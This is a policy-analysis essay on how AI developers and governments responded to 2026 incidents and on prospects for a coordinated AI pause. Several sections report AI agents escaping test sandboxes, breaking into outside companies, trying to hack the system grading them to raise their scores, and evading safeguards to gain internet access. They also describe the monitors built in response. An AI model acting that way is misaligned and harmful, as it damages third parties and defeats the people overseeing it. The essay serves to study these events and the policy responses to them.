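The one-quarter figure is also hard to apply to the public, because the minority in the experiment never wavered. Nearly half of Americans chose a pause in the Politico poll, but the 6% who ranked AI among their top two issues in June are a better measure of commitment.

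The experiment may be more relevant to what people inside AI companies feel able to say. Engineers and executives want to agree with their colleagues about what is reasonable, so a determined minority could make it normal to call for a slowdown. But the company would still earn just as much from training its next model.

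## What AI developers did after the 2026 agent incidents

Between July and November 2026, after the agent incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work. Some of these steps delayed them and probably cost them money, but each company decided on its own how much to hold back and when to resume.

### The break-in and the disclosures that followed

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cyberattack tasks in a closed environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test.

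Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, was the first to find the intrusion, using its own AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a swarm of agents that had spent a weekend in part of the company's systems, taken more than 17,000 recorded actions, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed that the agents were its own.

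Hugging Face's staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. In this case, the defenders needed an existing model that would accept their requests more than they needed a better one, which slightly supports the idea that a country can defend itself during a pause.

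The break-in did little damage, but the agents' behaviour alarmed Amodei. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

The other developers' disclosures made that easier to accept. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. On 30 July, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse model had broken into a company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. On 18 September, Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

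Within two months, four of the leading American developers had admitted to similar failures, which made it hard to blame one careless company. Google's incident happened before OpenAI's, but Google said nothing about it for four months and disclosed it only after the Wall Street Journal asked. That delay is a reason to doubt that developers would report violations of a pause.

### The letter and the summer pauses

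On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Fortune described it as a request for the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The signatories were therefore not yet asking for a slowdown.

A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so just over three-quarters came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) signed anonymously. Some senior people signed openly, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao.

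The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder quoted one of them, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, as saying that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Outsiders didn't have a finished plan either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had recently published a proposal in which countries coordinate before the United States regulates seriously at home. *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the group, says its researchers had spent most of a week working out how America could start by itself. People who study past policy windows would recognise the problem of having so little time to design rules for an industry.

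The training pauses were more concrete. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause and was the first breach he had felt "viscerally". At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. The model continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after it had encountered evidence that it was on the live internet.

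Both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and can learn to cheat to get it. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to examine the break-in, similarly concluded that the agents were trying to get a good score and had no long-term scheme.

Yudkowsky and Soares said that AI developers can't trace their failures as NASA's engineers did after the Apollo 1 fire, yet here two developers named a cause and changed something in response. But they had identified only the kind of training that produces such behaviour, which is like learning that the fire was electrical without finding the faulty wire. Most of the fixes that Nolan described don't change the models' goals. OpenAI built a monitor that alerts its staff to worrying activity and stops the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert within 30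 minutes. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

Security work also took people away from other projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that a quarter of the projects in production engineering had stopped while the company concentrated on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

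Some insiders credited the letter with the summer's pauses, but the timing doesn't fit well for OpenAI, because Altman had already described a training pause the week the letter appeared. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI, objected to how the company had made those decisions, including how soon it resumed training and testing the same models with only some of the problems fixed. The coalition said state attorneys general had already obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions of this kind. If so, at least one developer has an outside authority that could ask why a pause ended, though that authority has no power over its rivals.

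### September

Developers came to support a slower pace over most of the summer, although Berkowitz reports that the four biggest American ones endorsed it within nine hours. In late July, Altman said on a podcast that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. By 11 September he was telling his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that weekend.

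In the essay, Amodei explained why he favoured slowing down now but not in 2023. He thought the value of a slowdown had always depended on what developers would do with the extra time. Studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two of that research could greatly reduce the risk.

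Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would bring in outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

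Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would barely affect the race, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

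Soon afterwards, another incident led OpenAI to pause again. An internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission, and the company delayed training its most powerful models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Delo.ua's *Творец ChatGPT призвал замедлить развитие искусственного интеллекта* adds that the pause also covered testing, and that OpenAI said it had accepted real competitive losses. On 28 September, the company also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

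The second pause suggests that the first achieved too little, because OpenAI's models escaped again despite the measures it had taken over the summer. But OpenAI's response is also some evidence against normalisation. If people at the company had been getting used to such incidents, we would expect a weaker response to the second one. Instead, OpenAI stopped both training and testing its best models, and then gave up a release. However, two months is a short time to get used to such incidents, and the company was under far more scrutiny in September than in July.

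### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's largest step in his second essay, on 30 November. The company had moved pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese developers trail on average. On these figures, Anthropic gave up a good deal of ground to OpenAI but relatively little to Chinese developers.

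The pause may have slowed Anthropic less than it appears, because pretraining is only one stage of building a model. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages as part of its normal cycle, in which case it would have lost much less than six weeks. Another reader answered that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. That risk is a real deterrent, but an outsider can't tell an honest pause from a fake one that nobody has exposed yet.

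Tech Trenches gave several more reasons to doubt that the delay restrained Anthropic much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a training run that customers would not have noticed for months. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay became news. An index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay, but they evidently weren't greatly alarmed.

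Anthropic held back some newer models from general release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wanted its safety and security measures to catch up with development. This protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can still use those models internally.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This may matter more than the delay itself, because Anthropic can end the delay when it chooses but can't instantly make up the capability work those employees didn't do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a move helps both by slowing the racer and by speeding up safety improvements.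 The company also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The second essay also included a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every American frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement.

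A 60-day wait delays a developer's research by much less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, the researchers could have done the same 60 days of work in 50 with the new model, so the wait delays them by ten days. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its research by just over two days.

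These losses add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a detailed forecasting model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait, required of everyone by law, would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Even the longer delay is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

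This result depends on the forecasting model, and a waiting period would slow research more if each new AI model were a much bigger improvement on the last. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set the developer back 30 days instead of ten. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is also when a developer would be most tempted to break it.

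It is also unclear what would count as breaking Anthropic's rule, which exempts alignment, security and safety research and lets the company decide which projects qualify. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes, for example, could plausibly count as safety work, but it would also make the model more capable.

### A limit on how intelligent AI may become

Later on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published their own essay. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people, and loosening the limits as safety measures and human abilities improved. Developers would move to each new level of capability only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Because everyone would follow the same standard, careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones.

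This is closer to a coordinated pause than anything in Anthropic's list of voluntary measures, because it would bind rivals to stop at a limit they had agreed on beforehand. It resembles the *Coordinated Pausing* proposal, but adds a limit on overall capability to the tests for particular dangers. However, the standard the two men described doesn't exist yet, and they also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

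Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI suggested basing it on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a measure of how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log of the probability that the model gives each correct word)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI said it would publish how its models' perplexity had changed over time so that others could start to measure progress the same way.

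Perplexity has advantages for a treaty or industry standard. It is a single number, developers can calculate it while a model is still in training, and an outsider with access to the model can check it on text the developer has never seen. But it mainly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks, including hacking, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed that kind of training for this year's incidents. A perplexity limit might therefore have done nothing to prevent the July break-in, and a treaty or standard would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations.

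### The steps compared

The table compares developers' main steps with the four marks of a coordinated pause. Delaying a product's release doesn't count as restricting capability work.

| Step | Whom it covers | Does it restrict capability work? | Can outsiders check it? | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's summer pause | OpenAI | Some training | Outsiders reviewed the incident, not the pause | Two weeks |
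| Anthropic's summer pause | Anthropic | Some training | As above | Several weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | No | They are themselves a check | Open-ended |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Yes, for its most powerful models | Not independently | OpenAI decides |
| Halt to GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No, only release | Yes, customers can see it | OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Yes | Hardly | At least six weeks |
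| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Slightly | Hardly | Anthropic decides |
| Proposed 60–90 day wait | American developers, if Congress agrees | Somewhat | If the law provides for it | Until repealed |
| Proposed limit on superintelligence | Every developer that adopts it | Yes | Possibly | Not yet agreed |

The most restrictive steps each cover one company, and the two that would cover several are only proposals. The companies also paused at different times. When two developers pause in turn, each loses ground to the other and neither gains any assurance. Pausing together would have set both back less.

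The evaluators are the most promising item, because they could make a later promise believable to a rival. Anthropic has begun working with them, and in October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, an AI safety nonprofit. However, the blogger thezvi observes that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required tests and risk reports will have much effect unless somebody can act on a bad result. Trade secrets make any coordinated pause harder, because the more closely inspectors check for cheating, the more they see of what a rival would most like to know.

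Amodei hopes that companies will copy one another's good practices without an agreement, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks job applicants who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits this account. But companies copy a practice this way when it helps their reputation more than it sets them back, which may be true of accepting evaluators but is much less likely to be true of giving up half a lead.

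### How much the incidents caused

The summer pauses and OpenAI's September pause were clearly responses to incidents. Each came soon after an incident, which the company gave as its reason for pausing.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's November delay, by contrast, "was not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. This rules out a new incident as the trigger, but the July break-in could still have had a lasting effect, since he had named it in September as one of two things that changed his mind.

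The other was recursive self-improvement, and the evidence for it grew stronger during the autumn. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the pace has doubled, developers make a year's progress in six months, and a six-week delay recovers less than a quarter of the six months lost. Someone worried about this would want to slow down whether or not any agent had escaped.

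Some of Anthropic's caution also came before the break-in. In April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work. Amodei has said that it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a large part of its lead as a result. That four-month delay was longer than any that either company has announced since July. In June, Amodei was already complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move far too slowly for AI, and he compared them to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

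So Anthropic might well have delayed something that autumn even without the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in seems to have made more difference at OpenAI, whose chief executive had been a leading advocate of going faster, but it wasn't the only pressure there. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) presented his remarks to staff alongside Jacob Coxon's resignation a few days earlier and the approaching summit between Trump and Xi.

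Commercial motives are harder to assess because slowing down could both help and hurt Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, and describing a product as dangerously powerful can make it sound valuable. But Anthropic first disclosed the delay among the investor risks in its 26 October filing, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. If Anthropic had wanted the delay mainly as publicity, it would probably have announced it more prominently before the share sale, which raised $81 billion.

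Commercial interest explains what the companies chose to hold back better than it explains why they held back at all. They mostly gave up things that customers couldn't yet buy, and kept selling what was already on the market. GPT-6.1 Astra was the exception, but customers had not started to depend on it.

### Whether the developers want everyone to pause

Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

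Only the first reason depends on what rivals do, so it would disappear if China joined a verified pause, but the other two would remain. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. In the example with two developers, a pause could last because each player got 5 from pausing together and only 2 from racing together. If Amodei thinks a carefully paced race is worth more than a joint halt, those payoffs don't match his preferences. In that case, no assurance about China will make him choose the halt, although it might make him accept a much slower race.

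His present position makes sense for someone who trusts his own company more than its rivals. One of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated this with numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. The chance is then 60% if Anthropic stops alone, and 70% if it continues and has an even chance of getting there first. On these numbers, stopping alone would be a mistake, and Anthropic should call for everyone to slow down while continuing to race, which is roughly what it has done. OpenAI's leaders could use the same reasoning to justify continuing themselves.

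## What governments did after the 2026 agent incidents

A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs someone who can make those rivals slow down. Between July and early December 2026, governments questioned AI companies, asked them to hire auditors and agreed to warn one another about incidents. None of these measures limited how capable a model may become. The clearest binding limit on AI development was a US restriction on chips for China.

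### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

- Controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering outside systems.
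- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The promise to prevent hacking closely matches what went wrong over the summer. The accord also covers all five leading American developers, so none of them has to accept an auditor while an American rival refuses. Each company's earlier pause had applied only to itself.

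However, the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so a company could choose an undemanding auditor. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the results to its rivals or the government. In the earlier game, A needs to be confident that B will hold back, and a report that only B's directors have read doesn't give A that confidence. Publishing even a summary of each audit would make the accord much more useful for a later pause.

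Even a perfect audit would show only that a company's controls worked. The accord does not limit capability, so a company could comply fully while training new models as fast as it can.

The administration presented this as a strength. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the accord allows for its measures to become law later, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could grow into the kind of coordination Amodei wants, although a voluntary accord doesn't change competition law.

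Federal policy may have become lighter after the July break-in. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, and that in September the White House "apparently went in the other direction" by endorsing self-policing. The two schemes can coexist, but a government examination is a stronger check than one by an auditor the company picks.

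On 4 October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its stated purpose is to keep America the world leader in AI. The group could still recommend safety rules, but it is unlikely to recommend giving up any of that lead.

### Inquiries and laws

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission investigated leading AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The European Commission sent requests for information. In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry examined the breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

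The incidents didn't cause all of these government actions. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

Inquiries can reveal facts that companies would rather keep private, which matters when Google took four months to disclose a break-in. The Australian case is especially useful because the victim was a government that can examine its own records and has no leading AI company to protect. But Australia has little power over how fast American companies train models.

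The strongest US legal duties on AI developers come from two state laws, both passed before the Hugging Face break-in. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. The break-in may affect how officials enforce or amend these laws.

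California's definition of an incident also shows how hard it is to write such rules in advance. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but a break-in that hurt nobody might fit neither category.

Congress also had proposals to choose from when the agents got out. Senator Bernie Sanders had called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit AI development by restricting computing power. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed requiring federal testing of advanced models before release. Supporters of these proposals didn't have enough votes to pass them, and at the end of November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a law.

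Some politicians were trying to weaken AI developers' existing duties. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A national standard could help with a pause by binding every American developer equally. Overriding state laws without one would remove binding duties and leave only voluntary commitments.

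The European Union was better prepared. Its AI Act of 2024 gave the Commission powers to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. Those powers took effect in August 2026, within weeks of OpenAI's admission. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Such an order could cost the developer a lot of money, but the developer could still train the model in America, use it for its own research and sell it in other markets.

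### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

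A channel like this could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He thought it was unclear how the other government would show that it had not launched a deliberate attack.

A phone call wouldn't show much by itself. Suppose that Washington finds Chinese agents in its power grid and thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing sent them. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. A government that had made a mistake would always say so, but suppose one that had launched an attack would tell the same story 90% of the time. After the call, Washington should still think the chance of an attack is

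0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If Beijing also handed over computer records that only one attacker in ten could fake, the chance would fall to about 8%. The channel is therefore much more useful if both sides agree beforehand what evidence they will share. Doing so would also be practice for verifying a pause.

By mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments had said little about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash.

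The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, which may count as the exchange due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would be negotiated.

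The military promise extends the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise could reduce a serious danger, but it restricts how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. A foreign government also can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision carefully or just approved what the software recommended.

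Trump's mention of guardrails was still a change, since he had insisted that regulation would help China win. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, the day before he announced the guardrails, he opposed global regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants an agreement only between the United States and China. Such an agreement might be enough for a pause, because few other countries could take the lead soon.

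Other American actions suggested that the race would continue. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

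The restrictions have two opposite effects on the chance of a pause. A larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. It would also make Chinese leaders suspect that any pause was meant to keep China behind, much as Reagan suspected that a nuclear freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it takes much more fear of disaster to make the laggard stop than to make the frontrunner stop.

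Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution there, so the council can't impose a pause on either of them. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The November outages

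The July break-in had little effect on most people's lives. A series of technological failures in November did affect Americans, and for a few days nobody was sure whether AI was responsible.

On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights in three days, and this affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Within about a week, Microsoft's email, some banking services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also failed.

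The FAA quickly ruled out its own AI system, SMART, as the cause of the nationwide ground stop (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, relying on a conversation with unnamed technology executives, said on television that AI might have been responsible. He sounded much less worried before Congress on 18 November, when he said he was 98% confident that no adversary had hacked the system (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

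The ground stop turned out to have a mundane cause. A contractor installing a router in Arkansas didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect. Too much traffic went through a backup copper line, and older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The failure spread to 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres.

AI probably had more to do with some of the other outages, by exposing software flaws rather than by attacking systems. AI tools can find flaws very quickly, and companies and agencies sometimes take systems down as they hurry to repair them. Senator Mark Warner gave this explanation in WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report, also attributes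 the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA's failure to repairs to PHP, a programming language for websites. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) notes that it was unknown whether AI had found that flaw.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that the incidents were unrelated. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, thought that so many outages in a few days were too much of a coincidence. Some invented numbers suggest how both could be partly right. Suppose the country normally has one outage of this size a month, and that outages occur independently. The chance of four or more in a given ten days is then about 0.04%. If a rush of repairs makes outages ten times as common, the chance rises to 43%. Schumer's coincidence is therefore good evidence that something had changed, but not that anyone had attacked.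 (It is weaker evidence than it looks, because journalists report small failures more eagerly after a big one.)

Many people didn't believe the official account. The Associated Press's *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026) reports that even staunch Trump allies accused his administration of lying or hiding the true cause. People this distrustful of the authorities might also reject an accurate report that AI had caused a disaster.

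The policy steps were small, and none restricted AI development. Trump replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The FAA switched off the feature involved in the ground stop on more than 60 other routers and suspended further installations. The transport secretary asked for an independent investigation of the contractor. Mullin planned a phone call to ask companies to warn customers before large upgrades, but said he wasn't pressuring them. Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation.

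That is reasonable if a router caused the trouble. But Warner's explanation gives a reason to slow AI progress that barely depends on AI misbehaving. If new models reveal flaws faster than banks and agencies can safely repair them, slower progress would give those institutions time to catch up. Clayton instead told Congress that the country should use its increased computing power and capabilities against attackers who scan for weaknesses. Sceptics expect this kind of demand for more AI after any cyberattack.

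KJZZ connected the outages with Trump's announcement about guardrails, which came a week after the ground stop. The outages may have made him keener to announce something. But the two governments had already set a date in September for their November talks, and Trump played down the outages during his trip.

### Early steps or a substitute

Most of these measures help someone learn what a developer is doing. Far fewer limit what it may do.

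| Measure | What it requires or provides | Binding? | Does it limit development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | No | No |
| California and New York laws | Safety plans and incident reports | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Information, evaluations and possible withdrawal from the market | Yes | Only indirectly |
| US–China incident channel | Warnings between governments | No | No |
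| US–China military promise | Human involvement in decisions | No | No, only military use |
| American chip restrictions | Less computing power for China | Yes | Yes, for China |

An optimist can fairly reply that restraint has to begin with information, because a pause won't last unless rivals can detect cheating. It would need auditors, incident reports and a working channel between Washington and Beijing. The Cold War offers some support for this view. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and they signed the test ban less than two months later. By that standard, governments had not been slow as of December 2026.

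The sceptical reading is that these measures may weaken the pressure for stricter rules before anyone has written them, because a politician who has signed an accord or opened an inquiry can tell worried voters that something is happening. The Cold War also supports this reading, because both arsenals kept growing after the hotline and the treaty.

The evidence so far fits the sceptical reading somewhat better. The accord does not send audit results to anyone outside the company, and the governments' agreement does not require either side to share evidence. Measures meant to prepare for a pause would include both requirements, neither of which would have slowed anyone down. The Americans also restricted China's computing power without accepting any restriction on their own.

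This could change soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could specify what the guardrails require. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and some of them have criticised the administration for deferring too much to technology companies. Democrats could make the accord's audits legally mandatory and require companies to publish the results. A limit on training would be much harder to pass, because Trump can veto it and many voters who want slower AI also want to stay ahead of China.

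## Relying on a shock compared with preparing for one

Supporters of a limit on AI training don't yet have the votes for one. In the meantime, they can wait for an event bad enough to change politicians' minds, try to frighten people themselves, or prepare by doing work now that would help governments and companies respond well to a frightening event. People who say they are "hoping for a warning shot" often don't distinguish between these options, although someone could easily favour one and reject the others.

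### Waiting

The best case for waiting is that acting too early can waste effort. A bill that fails this year uses up money and goodwill, whereas the same bill might pass easily after an incident. Lawmakers who wait also have better evidence to work from. For example, rules written for the chatbots of 2023 might have missed agents that break into other companies' computers.

Events may also be moving toward a slowdown on their own. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out a "Plan A" in which the leading countries agree to slow the race. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts, with little confidence, that alarms are growing roughly as they would need to in order to scare governments into a similar agreement.

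Waiting for a better time to pause could mean waiting until it is too late. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to save a pause until AI could help with safety research, when even six months would achieve a lot. He thinks they were right and that the time has come. Next year's AI would help even more, but people can say that every year. A slowdown also takes a long time to coordinate, so people can't wait until the last moment to start.

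Waiting can also make a pause harder to enforce. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that the longer governments delay, the more likely AI chips are to spread too widely for anyone to monitor. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that after a crisis, politicians often choose whichever policies are ready and look easy.

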